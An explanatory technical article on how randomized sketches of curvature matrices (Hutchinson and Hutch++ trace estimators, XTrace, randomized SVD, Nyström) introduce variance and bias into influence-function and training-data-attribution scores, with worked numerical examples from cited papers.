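# How much error randomized curvature sketches add to influence and attribution claims

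## What are influence scores and curvature, and why are they estimated with random sketches?

Training data attribution traces a machine-learning model's behaviour back to the examples in its training set. The direct method is to delete an example, retrain the model and compare the results, which requires a full training run for every example. Influence functions replace the retraining with a formula. Statisticians developed them in the 1970s and 1980s, mostly for linear models and small datasets. Koh and Liang (2017) adapted them to neural networks in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, and researchers have since applied them to language models with about 50 billion parameters.

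In one test, Koh and Liang used influence scores to trace a model's errors to its training data. They trained the model to predict which diabetic patients would be readmitted to hospital, after removing most of the children from the training data so that three of the four left had been readmitted. The model then misjudged many children in the test set. Its coefficients did not clearly show why, since 14 of the 127 features had a larger coefficient than the one for being a child. But when Koh and Liang computed influence scores for one misjudged child, the four children in the training set were 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patient.

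The formula requires gradients, which take little compute, and the inverse of a curvature matrix, which describes how the training loss curves around the trained parameters. For a large model, that matrix is too large to store or invert. Researchers instead use small random summaries of it, called sketches, so the score varies somewhat with the random seed. How much of a score comes from the sketch rather than the training data depends on the quantity the sketch estimates.

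### Gradients and curvature matrices

Suppose a model with d parameters is trained on n examples. The loss on an example measures how badly the model predicts it. The loss gradient is a list of d numbers, each giving how fast the loss changes as one parameter increases. The Hessian is the d-by-d matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. Its eigenvectors are directions in parameter space, and each eigenvalue measures how sharply the average loss curves along its direction. The loss curves upward if the eigenvalue is positive, curves downward if it is negative, and barely curves if it is close to zero.

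Neural networks usually have Hessians with some negative eigenvalues, which make the inverse unreliable, so most attribution work substitutes a better-behaved matrix. *Better Hessians Matter* (Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues, 2025) splits the Hessian into the Gauss-Newton matrix and a remainder. The Gauss-Newton matrix is the curvature the loss would have if the network's outputs were a linear function of its parameters, and for the usual losses it has no negative eigenvalues. The remainder contains the second derivatives of the network's outputs, each multiplied by the derivative of the loss with respect to that output, and it can add positive or negative curvature.

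The Fisher matrix has a different starting point, in probability. For each training input, draw a label from the model's own predicted distribution, compute the loss gradient for that label, and multiply the gradient by its own transpose. The average over all inputs and all possible draws is the Fisher matrix. The empirical Fisher uses the actual training labels in place of the drawn ones. (Despite its name it is therefore not a sample estimate of the Fisher.)

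These matrices coincide only under conditions that Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019), in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent*, set out:

- The Fisher equals the Gauss-Newton matrix for squared error and for cross-entropy, the standard loss of classifiers and language models.
- The Gauss-Newton matrix approaches the Hessian as the model's errors on its training data shrink, and equals it when the fit is perfect.
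- The empirical Fisher approaches the Fisher at a minimum of the loss if the model can reproduce the true distribution of labels and there is enough data to find it.

Kunstner and colleagues think the last condition is unlikely to hold in practice, and a least-squares example shows what goes wrong. The Gauss-Newton matrix gives every example the same weight, while the empirical Fisher multiplies each example's contribution by its squared error. An example that the model misses by 0.1 therefore counts a hundredth as much as one it misses by 1. When the fit is perfect, the empirical Fisher is zero, but the Hessian in general is not.

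Attribution methods still use both kinds. *A Unified Theory of Random Projection for Influence Functions* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) lists the Gauss-Newton matrix and the empirical Fisher as the typical choices. Let F be whichever matrix a method uses, with eigenvalues σ_j.

### From reweighting to a score

An influence score estimates how the loss on a query would change if one training example were given slightly more weight during training. Let g be the training example's loss gradient and g' the query's, both at the trained parameters. Koh and Liang's derivation assumes that training has reached the minimum of the average loss and that the Hessian H is positive definite there.

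1. Add a small extra weight ε to the training example. The minimum moves by some small shift Δ.
2. At the new minimum the total gradient is again zero. The old gradient was zero too, so to first order HΔ + εg = 0.
3. Solving for the shift gives Δ = −εH⁻¹g.
4. The query's loss changes by g'ᵀΔ, which is −ε g'ᵀH⁻¹g.

Deleting the example corresponds to ε = −1/n, and so raises the query's loss by about g'ᵀH⁻¹g divided by n. With F in place of H, and a small positive number λ added to every eigenvalue, the influence score is

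g'ᵀ(F + λI)⁻¹g.

A positive score then marks a helpful example, one whose removal would hurt the prediction. Some papers, including *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025), keep the minus sign from step 4, so their positive scores mark harmful examples.

Without the inverse, the score would be the dot product of two gradients. The inverse shrinks the gradient components along directions where the loss curves sharply, since moving the parameters that way would greatly increase the loss on other training examples, and enlarges the components along flat directions. An example's score on itself is its self-influence. Koh and Liang flipped 10% of the labels in a spam dataset and found that checking emails in order of self-influence corrected the labels faster than checking those with the highest loss.

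### Damping and effective dimension

λ is the damping. Real networks rarely satisfy the derivation's assumptions, because training stops early and the Hessian may have zero or negative eigenvalues. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022) describes the usual remedy, which is to replace the Hessian with a Gauss-Newton matrix plus damping, a sum that always has an inverse. Koh and Liang instead added damping of 0.01 to the Hessian itself for a small convolutional network that had not converged. The predicted changes in loss had a correlation of 0.86 with the changes they measured after further training without each example.

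Damping also limits how many directions matter. After inversion, a direction with eigenvalue σ_j receives the weight 1/(σ_j + λ), which can never exceed 1/λ. Where σ_j is much larger than λ, the curvature sets the weight; where it is much smaller, the damping does. The effective dimension, the sum of σ_j/(σ_j + λ) over all eigenvalues, roughly counts the directions of the first kind. Take a matrix with just three eigenvalues:

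| Eigenvalue | Share of the total | σ/(σ+λ) when λ = 1 | σ/(σ+λ) when λ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.0% | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.99% | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| 0.01 | 0.0099% | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| Sum | 101.01 in all | 1.50 | 2.49 |

This matrix has rank 3 regardless of the damping. Its effective dimension is 1.5 with strong damping and about 2.5 with weak damping. The effective dimension also depends on the choice of F. If the empirical Fisher is a hundred times smaller than the Gauss-Newton matrix, the same λ damps it a hundred times as heavily.

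### The scale of the problem

For a model with 7 billion parameters, F has about 5×10¹⁹ entries. Storing them at two bytes each would take nearly 100 exabytes, and a standard inversion would take on the order of 10²⁹ operations. *Steering by Influence* (October 2026) still described the exact damped inverse as intractable for modern language models.

Multiplying F by a single vector z is far easier. For the Hessian, taking the dot product of the gradient with z and differentiating the result gives Hz without forming H. In *Position*, Dangel, Eschenhagen and colleagues (2025) report measurements showing that such a product takes two to four times as long as a gradient. In *Revisiting Inverse Hessian Vector Products for Calculating Influence Functions*, Klochkov and Liu (2024) approximate a Gauss-Newton product with three forward passes and one backward pass, and run the method on 7-billion-parameter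 language models with four GPUs. These figures are for one batch of data. An exact product with F would need a pass over the entire training set, so researchers usually use a random minibatch instead.

Klochkov and Liu's measurements also suggest why small summaries might suffice. For the 7-billion-parameter model Llama-1, they estimate a largest eigenvalue of about 1,600 and an average eigenvalue of about 0.000006, so the eigenvalues sum to about 40,000. Since σ/(σ+λ) is at most σ/λ, the effective dimension at their illustrative damping of 5 is at most about 8,000, roughly a millionth of the number of parameters.

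Some shortcuts rely mostly on simplifying assumptions about the structure of the curvature. EK-FAC, a common one, treats each layer separately and builds its curvature from two much smaller matrices, then refits the eigenvalues. These assumptions introduce errors that can make influence scores worse. In experiments on small networks that classify images of digits, Hong and colleagues found that better approximations of the Hessian consistently gave better influence scores.

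### Totals, leading directions and inverses

Random methods estimate three different things. The simplest is the trace of F, which is the sum of its eigenvalues. To estimate it, we draw a random vector z, called a probe, whose entries are uncorrelated with mean zero and variance one, and compute zᵀFz. This adds up the eigenvalues, each weighted by the squared overlap between z and its eigenvector. The weights are each one on average, so the expected value of the estimate is the trace. Epperly, Kressner and Nakatsukasa (2026), in *Randomized algorithms in numerical linear algebra for scientific computing*, note that such estimates are often accurate to only a few digits, which is often enough. They also explain that the probes need to be random because, for any fixed choice of probes, there is some matrix whose important directions they nearly miss.

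Random sketches can also estimate the leading directions of F, those with the largest eigenvalues. Multiplying F by several probes stretches each probe most along these directions, so the products tend to line up with them and can be used to build a low-rank approximation of F.

An influence score is harder because it involves the inverse. One approach, which Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, popularised in an undamped form, is to project every gradient down to m numbers with a random m-by-d matrix P. The damped version of the score becomes

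(Pg')ᵀ(PFPᵀ + λI)⁻¹(Pg),

and the matrix to invert is now only m by m. The customary justification is the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, by which a random projection roughly preserves the distances among a finite set of vectors. Hu and colleagues object that this is the wrong guarantee, since projection also changes the matrix to be inverted, and preserving distances does not control what happens to the inverse.

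Suppose a sketch of the three-eigenvalue matrix captures the first two eigenvalues perfectly but records the third as 0 instead of 0.01. The trace is wrong by one part in ten thousand, and the leading directions are exactly right. Now take an example whose gradient has length one and points along the third direction. With λ = 0.01, its true self-influence is 1/0.02, or 50, but the sketch gives 1/0.01, or 100. With λ = 1, the same missing eigenvalue causes an error of only 1%. An accurate trace estimate therefore doesn't guarantee accurate influence scores, and we can't judge whether a sketch is good enough for them without knowing the damping λ.

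### Bias, variance and standard error

If a sketch is repeated many times with fresh random seeds, the results scatter around a mean. Their variance is the average squared distance from that mean, and its square root, the standard deviation, is the typical size of the scatter. Bias is the gap between the mean and the exact value. Averaging s independent results divides the variance by s, so the standard error, the typical scatter of the average, falls with the square root of s. If a single result has a standard deviation of 10%, the average of 100 results has a standard error of 1%. Averaging does not reduce bias, so a bias of 5% would still be 5% after a million results.

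The trace estimate has no bias, so more probes always help, but inverting an unbiased sketch can introduce bias. Suppose the true curvature in some direction is 1 and a sketch returns 0.5 or 1.5 with equal chance. The sketch is right on average, but the inverses are 2 and 0.67, which average 1.33. Dereziński, Liao and colleagues (2020), in *Sparse sketches with small inversion bias*, call this inversion bias and give an exact formula for one case. When a Gaussian random matrix compresses the rows of a dataset with 100 columns down to 200 rows, the undamped inverse is on average 200/99 times too large, or about double. A simple rescaling removes the bias in that case. The same mechanism applies to influence scores, but the exact factor does not, because this sketch compresses data rows and attribution methods compress parameters.

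Not every random method has this bias. LiSSA, the iterative solver that Koh and Liang adopted, never inverts a random matrix. It builds the inverse from repeated matrix-vector products, using a fresh minibatch at each step. The average of its runs approaches the exact answer as the number of steps grows, but Klochkov and Liu showed that single runs may fail to converge if the batches are too small. For Llama-1, at the same damping of 5, they recommend at least 50 tokens per batch and about 1,000 steps.

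### The linear datamodeling score

The usual test of an attribution method is the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which Park and colleagues introduced. To compute it, researchers draw many equal-sized random subsets of the training data and retrain the model on each. For a given query, the method's prediction for a subset is the sum of the scores of the examples in it. The LDS is the rank correlation between these predictions and the retrained models' outputs, averaged over queries. A value of 1 means the method ranks the subsets perfectly, and 0 means no relation.

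Park and colleagues suggest using 100 to 500 retrained models for this test. *Bergson* (2026), which describes an open-source attribution library, used 400 retrainings of the small language model GPT-2 to compare four methods on 50 test items. Retraining this many times takes too much compute for routine use on large models. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) points out that the test also evaluates only sums of individual scores, which can miss the joint effect of several examples.

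An LDS also contains noise unrelated to the quality of the attributions. Training the same model twice on the same subset gives different outputs, and *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse, 2026) shows that this pulls the measured correlation towards zero. In the paper's image-classification experiment, the variance from retraining was typically 3.4 times the variance between subsets. By its formula, a true correlation of 0.50 would then be measured as about 0.39, even after averaging five retrainings per subset. Randomness in the attribution method lowers the score in the same way, and the paper lists random projections and the choice of trained model among its sources. A low LDS may therefore be due to a noisy sketch, noisy retraining or a poor method, and the score alone is not enough to tell which.

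## How accurate is a random estimate of total curvature?

The trace of F, the sum of its eigenvalues, measures total curvature. Klochkov and Liu use it to choose batch sizes for LiSSA, and *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) uses it to measure how flat the loss is around a trained model. Computing the trace exactly from matrix-vector products would take d products, one for each parameter. A random estimate takes far fewer, and its variance has a simple exact formula.

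### The Hutchinson estimator

The standard method draws s independent probes z and averages zᵀFz over them. It is usually named after Hutchinson, who proposed random-sign probes in 1989, although Girard had published a version two years earlier. Epperly (2025), in *Make the Most of What You Have*, notes that related estimates appeared in quantum physics as early as the 1920s.

The estimator is unbiased. zᵀFz is the sum of F_jk z_j z_k over all pairs of indices j and k. The terms with j ≠ k average to zero, leaving the diagonal entries of F, which add up to the trace.

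The variance depends on the kind of probe. A Gaussian probe has the same distribution in any rotated coordinate system, so we can use the eigenvectors of F as axes. Then zᵀFz becomes the sum of σ_j u_j², where the u_j are independent standard normal variables. Each u_j² has variance 2, so one probe has variance 2Σσ_j², and the average of s probes has variance

2‖F‖²/s.

Here ‖F‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries of F. For a symmetric matrix, this sum equals the sum of the squared eigenvalues.

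With random-sign probes, each entry of z is +1 or −1 with equal chance, so z_j² is always one and the diagonal of F contributes no noise. All the noise comes from the terms 2F_jk z_j z_k with j < k. *The Composition Gap in Dataset Distillation* (2026) gives a short proof that these terms are uncorrelated, so the variance is 2/s times the sum of the squared off-diagonal entries. If F is diagonal, a single probe gives the exact trace.

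The 2-by-2 matrix with 2 in both diagonal positions and 1 in the other two has eigenvalues 3 and 1 and trace 4. A Gaussian probe estimates this trace with variance 2 × (9 + 1) = 20. A sign probe returns either 6 or 2, so its variance is 4. Epperly recommends against Gaussian probes because of their higher variance, and gives a second alternative, probes drawn uniformly from a sphere. Their variance depends on how far the eigenvalues lie from their mean, and is 2 in this example.

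The advantage of sign probes over Gaussian ones can be small, however. If a large eigenvalue has an eigenvector spread over millions of parameters, almost all of the sum of the matrix's squared entries comes from off the diagonal, and sign probes are about as noisy as Gaussian ones.

### Flat and concentrated spectra

For most purposes, the relevant error is the error as a fraction of the trace. With s Gaussian probes, the relative standard error is √(2/(s r)), where r is the squared trace divided by ‖F‖². *Predictive Geometry of Hidden Trajectories in Transformers* (2026) calls r the participation-ratio effective rank. For a matrix without negative eigenvalues, r ranges from 1, when only one eigenvalue is nonzero, to d, when all the eigenvalues are equal. Unlike the effective dimension, r does not depend on the damping.

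| r | Error with 10 probes | Error with 100 probes | Probes needed for 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 14% | 20,000 |
| 4 | 22% | 7% | 5,000 |
| 100 | 4.5% | 1.4% | 200 |
| 10,000 | 0.45% | 0.14% | 2 |

The second row is the best case for a matrix with one eigenvalue equal to half the trace. That eigenvalue alone contributes a quarter of the squared trace to ‖F‖², so r is at most 4. The error is therefore at least 22% with 10 probes and 7% with 100, and reducing it to 1% takes at least 5,000.

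A probe gives a more accurate estimate on a flat spectrum because it adds up many independent terms of similar size, and their errors largely cancel. When one eigenvalue dominates, the estimate depends mostly on a single random number, the squared overlap between the probe and that eigenvalue's eigenvector.

Researchers can check which case they are in with almost no extra computation. The average of ‖Fz‖² over probes estimates ‖F‖², so the products already computed for the trace also give an estimate of r. *Task-Induced Riemannian Metrics for Vision Transformer Feature Spaces* (2026) uses 100 sign probes and reports a relative error of about 5% or less. With 100 Gaussian probes, the error would be about the same or smaller whenever r is at least 8.

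The effective dimension is also a trace, that of F(F + λI)⁻¹, and is easier to estimate. This matrix has eigenvalues between 0 and 1, so the sum of their squares is at most their sum. The relative standard error with s Gaussian probes is therefore at most √(2/s) divided by the square root of the effective dimension. For an effective dimension of 1,000, even one probe would give an error of at most 4.5%. But each probe now requires solving a linear system. *Global Lanczos with stochastic error correction for trace estimation of matrix functions* (2026) points out that estimates of this kind have two sources of error, the random probes and the approximate calculation for each probe.

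### Negative eigenvalues

The trace of the Hessian is harder to estimate than that of the Gauss-Newton or Fisher matrix, because the Hessian's positive and negative eigenvalues cancel in the trace, but their squares add up in the variance. For example, a matrix whose only non-zero eigenvalues are 10 and 9 and a matrix whose only non-zero eigenvalues are 10 and −9 both have ‖F‖² = 181, so a Gaussian probe has a standard deviation of about 19 on either. The first matrix has a trace of 19, so about 100 probes reduce the standard error to 10% of the trace. The second has a trace of 1, so the same relative accuracy takes 36,200 probes.

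A small Hessian trace is also ambiguous, even when exact. The loss may be flat in every direction, or it may curve steeply upward in some directions and downward in others. The estimate of ‖F‖² distinguishes these cases because it is small only when the loss is flat.

### Hutch++

If a few eigenvalues cause most of the noise, it makes sense to handle them separately, as *Hutch++* (Meyer, Musco and colleagues, 2021) does. From here on, s is the total number of products with F.

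1. Multiply F by s/3 random probes. The products lean towards the leading eigenvectors. Convert them into perpendicular unit vectors, and make these the columns of a matrix Q. (This is also how a randomized SVD, a common method of low-rank approximation, begins.)
2. Multiply F by the s/3 columns of Q and compute the trace of QᵀFQ. This is the exact trace of F within the subspace that the columns span.
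3. Draw s/3 fresh probes, subtract the part of each that lies in the subspace, and apply the Hutchinson estimator to what is left.
4. Add the results of steps 2 and 3.

The fresh probes are independent of Q, so the sum is unbiased even if Q captures the leading directions poorly. A poor Q only increases the variance in step 3.

For matrices without negative eigenvalues, the saving follows from a bound on the eigenvalues that Q misses. If Q captures the k largest eigenvalues perfectly, the next eigenvalue is at most 1/k of the trace, because k others are at least as large. The squares of the remaining eigenvalues sum to at most the largest of them times their sum, and so to at most the squared trace divided by k. Averaging ℓ Gaussian probes over this remainder gives a variance of at most 2/(kℓ) times the squared trace. Since k and ℓ both grow in proportion to s, the standard error falls like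 1/s instead of 1/√s. A relative error of ε therefore requires on the order of 1/ε products instead of 1/ε².

Q is not perfect in practice, but Meyer and colleagues show that one round of multiplication makes it good enough. For a variant with Gaussian probes in step 1 and a slightly different split of the budget, they bound the standard error by 4/(s − 2) times the trace. A standard error of 1% therefore needs at most 402 products, compared with up to 20,000 for the plain estimator with Gaussian probes. They also prove that no method based on matrix-vector products can beat order 1/ε products on every matrix of this kind, except by a logarithmic factor.

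Hutch++ loses its advantage on a flat spectrum because there are no dominant directions to remove. Only a third of its products go towards averaging, so its standard error is about √3 times that of the plain estimator. Epperly warns that the faster rate is easy to misinterpret. It bounds the error for the worst matrix with a given trace, and the error for many matrices is much smaller. For a matrix with a million equal eigenvalues, 100 Gaussian probes give the trace to within about 0.014%, while the Hutch++ bound for 100 products is 4%.

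Meyer and colleagues tested both methods on random 5,000-by-5,000 matrices whose eigenvalues fell off as a power of their rank. Hutch++ was much more accurate than the plain estimator when the eigenvalues fell as the inverse square, which made ‖F‖ 63% of the trace. The two methods did about equally well when the eigenvalues fell as the inverse square root and ‖F‖ was 2% of the trace.

Hutch++ also works with negative eigenvalues, but its guarantee is then relative to the sum of the eigenvalues' absolute values. The method can remove a few large eigenvalues that cancel, along with their noise, but it can't do this for thousands of small ones. In the same paper, Hutch++ clearly beat the plain estimator at counting triangles in two networks, a problem whose matrices have large eigenvalues of both signs.

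Memory also limits Hutch++ on large models, because it has to store all the columns of Q, while the plain estimator needs only one probe at a time. With a budget of 100 products and a 7-billion-parameter model, Q has 33 columns of 14 gigabytes each at two bytes per number, or about 460 gigabytes. Making the columns perpendicular also takes time that grows with s². In *Optimal Stochastic Trace Estimation in Generative Modeling*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2025) used Hutch++ in training image and time-series generators. Recomputing Q at every step took too long, so they kept each Q for several steps, assuming that the leading directions change slowly.

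### XTrace

Hutch++ uses one set of probes to find the leading directions and another to estimate the remainder. Epperly, Tropp and Webber (2023), in *XTrace*, use every probe for both purposes:

1. Draw s/2 probes and multiply F by each.
2. Set one probe aside and build a basis Q from the products of all the others.
3. Compute the trace within that basis exactly, and use the probe set aside to estimate the remainder.
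4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each probe in turn, and average the s/2 results.

Setting a probe aside keeps it independent of the basis, so each of the s/2 estimates is unbiased. The bases differ so little that they can all be computed from one shared basis, so the method doesn't need a new set of products for each. Multiplying F by the shared basis takes the other s/2 products.

The bases in XTrace have nearly s/2 columns, compared with s/3 in Hutch++, which helps most when the eigenvalues fall quickly. Epperly and colleagues tested both methods on a 1,000-by-1,000 matrix with 50 eigenvalues of 1 and 950 of 0.001. XTrace needed about 120 products to reach a relative error of 0.0001, and Hutch++ needed about 160. On a matrix whose eigenvalues ranged only from 3 down to 1, neither method had a notable advantage over the plain estimator.

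XTrace also estimates its own error from the spread of the s/2 results, treating them as independent. These results share most of their probes and tend to have a small positive correlation, so the error estimate is usually slightly too low. In a physics problem with a known answer, the average estimated error was within a factor of 3.2 of the true average error.

### The diagonal of F

Some methods need the individual diagonal entries of F, not just their sum. A similar estimator multiplies each entry of z by the corresponding entry of Fz and averages the products over probes. With sign probes, the estimate of F_jj is unbiased, and its variance is 1/s times the sum of the squares of the other entries in row j.

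Estimates of individual diagonal entries can be very noisy even when the trace estimate is good. Suppose F has a single non-zero eigenvalue, and the entries of its eigenvector all have the same magnitude. Then all entries of F also have the same magnitude. With a million parameters and 100 sign probes, the trace estimate has a relative standard error of 14%, but the estimate of each diagonal entry has a standard error of 100 times the entry's value, because the other 999,999 entries in its row all add noise.

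*Importance-Guided Basis Selection for Low-Rank Decomposition of Large Language Models* (2026) gives a more reassuring bound for Hessians whose eigenvalues decay as a power law. The variances of the diagonal estimates sum to at most a constant times the square of the largest eigenvalue, divided by s, no matter how many parameters the model has. But the example above also satisfies a bound of this kind. Individual entries can still be inaccurate when the total variance is limited, because they shrink as the same curvature spreads over more parameters.

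Removing the leading directions also helps when estimating the diagonal. Epperly and colleagues adapted XTrace to this task and tested it on a matrix with steeply falling eigenvalues, derived from a network of 2,361 yeast proteins. After 200 matrix-vector products, the adapted method's largest error was about 100,000 times smaller than the plain diagonal estimator's.

### Probe noise and minibatch noise in real models

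The formulas so far assume exact products with F, but computing the products on random minibatches adds noise. If F̃ is the curvature matrix of one minibatch, and each evaluation uses a fresh Gaussian probe z and a fresh minibatch, then the variance of zᵀF̃z is the variance of the trace of F̃ across minibatches plus the average of 2‖F̃‖². The first term would remain even if we knew each minibatch's trace exactly, so a better choice of probe doesn't reduce it, though larger minibatches do.

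Klochkov and Liu measured the Gauss-Newton matrix of two image classifiers and three language models in this way, using 1,600 evaluations per trace. The last column of the table shows the relative standard error that 1,600 Gaussian probes would have on the exact matrix, calculated from Klochkov and Liu's estimates of ‖F‖.

| Model | Average eigenvalue | Relative standard error | Largest eigenvalue | Largest as a share of the trace | Error from probes alone |
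|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 (11 million parameters) | 1.32 × 10⁻³ | under 0.4% | 270 | 1.9% | – |
| ResNet-50 (25 million) | 8.17 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.3% | 470 | 2.3% | – |
| OPT (1.3 billion) | 9.28 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.8% | 780 | 6.5% | 0.9% |
| Llama-1 (7 billion) | 5.69 × 10⁻⁶ | 12% | 1,600 | 4.0% | 0.3% |
| Mistral (7 billion) | 8.18 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.6% | 5,600 | 1.0% | 0.2% |

The last column is blank for the image classifiers because their published values of ‖F‖ are larger than their traces, which is impossible for a matrix without negative eigenvalues. The values for the language models are possible but come without standard errors.

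None of these models has an eigenvalue close to half the trace. For Llama-1, r is about 114, so 100 Gaussian probes on the exact matrix would give an error of about 1.3%. The reported error is 12% after 1,600 evaluations, so a single evaluation had a standard deviation of nearly five times the trace. Probe noise on the exact matrix accounts for only about 0.1% of that variance. The rest must come from the minibatches and perhaps from numerical error, since Klochkov and Liu approximate derivatives by finite differences. Larger minibatches might therefore have reduced the error much more than Hutch++, which would probably have helped little.

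A standard error includes minibatch noise only if the minibatches vary. If every probe uses the same minibatch, adding probes makes the estimate converge on the trace of that minibatch's matrix and shrinks the standard error towards zero, however unrepresentative the minibatch is. The study of chemical language models uses as many Gaussian probes as minibatches, so its estimate includes both probe noise and minibatch noise but doesn't separate them. A researcher can separate them by running several probes on each of several minibatches and comparing the spread within minibatches with the spread between them.

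Minibatches also bias the estimate of ‖F‖² upward, because squaring turns the minibatch noise in F̃z into a positive contribution to the average of ‖F̃z‖². *The Composition Gap in Dataset Distillation* includes a related warning that multiplying a vector twice by the same minibatch Hessian and averaging over minibatches does not give the product with the squared full Hessian. Klochkov and Liu avoid the bias in ‖F‖² by multiplying each probe by two independent minibatch matrices and taking the dot product of the results.

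The paper reports the largest eigenvalues without uncertainty intervals. It estimates them by projecting F down to a much smaller random matrix and computing that matrix's largest eigenvalue, and it suggests a sketch size of m = 5,000. The theory it cites bounds the error by a multiple of ‖F‖/√m. For Llama-1, ‖F‖/√m is about 53, or 3% of the largest eigenvalue, but the paper does not give the multiple. The bound also excludes minibatch noise, which the paper sets aside because the goal was only a rough value.

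That precision is enough for choosing a batch size. The recommended batch size for Llama-1 is twice the trace divided by the largest eigenvalue, or 50 tokens, and an error of 12% in the trace would change it by about 6 tokens. Comparisons between models or checkpoints, which also occur in safety work, need more precision. The difference between two independent estimates with errors of 12% each has a standard error of about 17%, so a real fall of 20% in the trace would be hard to distinguish from noise. Using the same probes and minibatches for both checkpoints can reduce this error considerably, because noise common to both estimates cancels in the subtraction.

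## What does a randomized low-rank approximation do to the inverse?

Small eigenvalues add so little to a trace that an estimate can omit them, but an influence score must account for them because the inverse gives them the largest weights. A low-rank approximation describes F by a few leading eigenvectors and their eigenvalues, which often account for much of the total curvature. Its accuracy for influence scores depends mainly on the weight it gives to the directions it leaves out.

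### The randomized SVD

The randomized SVD starts from the same kind of basis as Hutch++ and turns it into approximate eigenvectors. Halko, Martinsson and Tropp (2009), in *Finding structure with randomness*, set out the method. To find k leading directions:

1. Draw k + p random probes, where p is a small surplus, and multiply F by each.
2. Build the basis Q from the products, as in Hutch++.
3. Multiply F by the columns of Q. This gives QᵀF, which has only k + p rows.
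4. Compute the exact singular value decomposition of this small matrix and multiply the resulting directions by Q to return to the full parameter space. If F has no negative eigenvalues, the singular values estimate its largest eigenvalues. Keep the top k.

Number the eigenvalues from largest to smallest, and measure the error by the most that F − QQᵀF can stretch a vector of length one. No approximation of rank k can have an error below σ_{k+1}, the largest eigenvalue it has to discard. Halko and colleagues prove that with Gaussian probes the average error is at most

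(1 + 4√(k+p)/(p−1) · √d) σ_{k+1}.

The surplus p is called oversampling, and it makes the probes much less likely to nearly miss one of the leading directions. For k = 100, the fraction in the bound falls from 40 at p = 2 to 4.7 at p = 10. Halko and colleagues report that a surplus of 5 or 10 often gives excellent results.

The factor √d, about 84,000 for a 7-billion-parameter model, covers the worst case, in which billions of discarded eigenvalues are all as large as σ_{k+1} and together make the basis less accurate. A sharper bound, which Epperly reviews, uses the sizes of the discarded eigenvalues. With 2k probes and a large k, the mean squared error is at most about 3[σ²_{k+1} + (7.4/k)Σσ_j²], where the sum runs over all the discarded eigenvalues. If they fall quickly, this bound depends little on the number of parameters.

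When the eigenvalues fall slowly, power iteration helps. Multiplying the products by F another 2q times raises each eigenvalue's effect to the power 2q + 1, so an eigenvalue half as large as another contributes an eighth as much when q = 1. For 7 billion parameters, k = 100 and 200 probes, the bound of Halko and colleagues falls from about 48,000 times σ_{k+1} without power iteration to 36 times with q = 1 and 9 times with q = 2. Each step in q adds two passes over the matrix to the original two, and no number of passes brings the bound below σ_{k+1}.

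### The Nyström approximation

If F has no negative eigenvalues, the Nyström approximation needs only one product per probe. Put m random probes in the columns of a matrix Ω. The approximation is

F̂ = (FΩ)(ΩᵀFΩ)⁻¹(FΩ)ᵀ.

The Nyström approximation F̂ agrees with F exactly on the probes, since F̂Ω = FΩ. *Randomized Nyström Preconditioning* (Frangella, Tropp and Udell, 2021) bounds its average error with m = 2r − 1 Gaussian probes by 3σ_r plus about 30/r times the sum of the eigenvalues from σ_r onwards. The bound uses the sum of the small eigenvalues, not of their squares, so a long tail of small eigenvalues reduces accuracy more than in the randomized SVD. Epperly notes that the randomized SVD is usually more accurate at equal rank, but it uses twice as many products with F. If the Nyström method spends the extra products on one round of power iteration, it is always at least as accurate.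 *Efficient Error and Variance Estimation for Randomized Matrix Computations* (Epperly and Tropp, 2022) shows how to estimate the error in approximating F from products already computed.

The Nyström approximation's curvature in any direction is at most that of F. The approximation equals F^{1/2}ΠF^{1/2}, where Π is a projection onto a subspace, and the projection can only remove curvature. For example, if F has eigenvalues 1 and 0.1 and a single probe has equal components along both eigenvectors, the approximation has eigenvalues 0.92 and 0.

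Inversion reverses this order, so with the same damping, every self-influence computed from F̂ is exact or too high, whatever the random seed. A score between two different examples can be too high or too low.

### What happens to the discarded directions

Suppose F has eigenvalues 1, 0.1 and 0.001, the damping λ is 0.01, and a low-rank approximation captures the first two directions perfectly. The missing eigenvalue is 0.1% of the largest, so by most standards this is an excellent approximation of F. There are two common ways to invert it. Truncation inverts only the captured directions and gives the third a weight of zero. The other method adds the damping to the whole approximation before inverting, which gives the third direction a weight of 1/λ.

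| Eigenvalue | Exact weight | Weight after truncation | Weight with damping added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 0.1 | 9.1 | 9.1 | 9.1 |
| 0.001 | 90.9 | 0 | 100 |
| Sum | 101.0 | 10.1 | 110.1 |

The last row is the self-influence of an example whose gradient has a component of 1 along each eigenvector. Truncation underestimates it by 90%, while adding the damping overestimates it by 9%. Truncation's error in a direction it drops is always 100%. Adding the damping multiplies the correct weight of a missing direction by 1 + σ/λ, which gives a 10% error here because the missing eigenvalue σ is a tenth of the damping λ.

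Frangella and colleagues prove a matching bound for the second method. If F̂ never overestimates F and underestimates it by at most E in any direction, no weight is wrong by more than (1/λ) · E/(E + λ). With E = 0.001 and λ = 0.01, this is 9.09, the gap between 100 and 90.9.

The table assumes equal gradient components, but real training gradients tend to have smaller components along flat directions. If F is the empirical Fisher, the average squared component along an eigenvector equals its eigenvalue. Each direction then contributes σ_j/(σ_j + λ) to the average self-influence of the training examples, and the total is the effective dimension. In the example these contributions are 0.99, 0.91 and 0.09, so truncation loses about 5% of the average self-influence. But a large model can have thousands of moderately flat directions. If the effective dimension is 1,000, the top 100 directions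 account for at most 10% of the average self-influence.

Adding the damping is more accurate than truncation but less convenient. It gives everything outside the captured directions a weight of 1/λ, so the score includes the dot product of the two full gradients, whereas truncation needs only k numbers per example, one for each captured direction.

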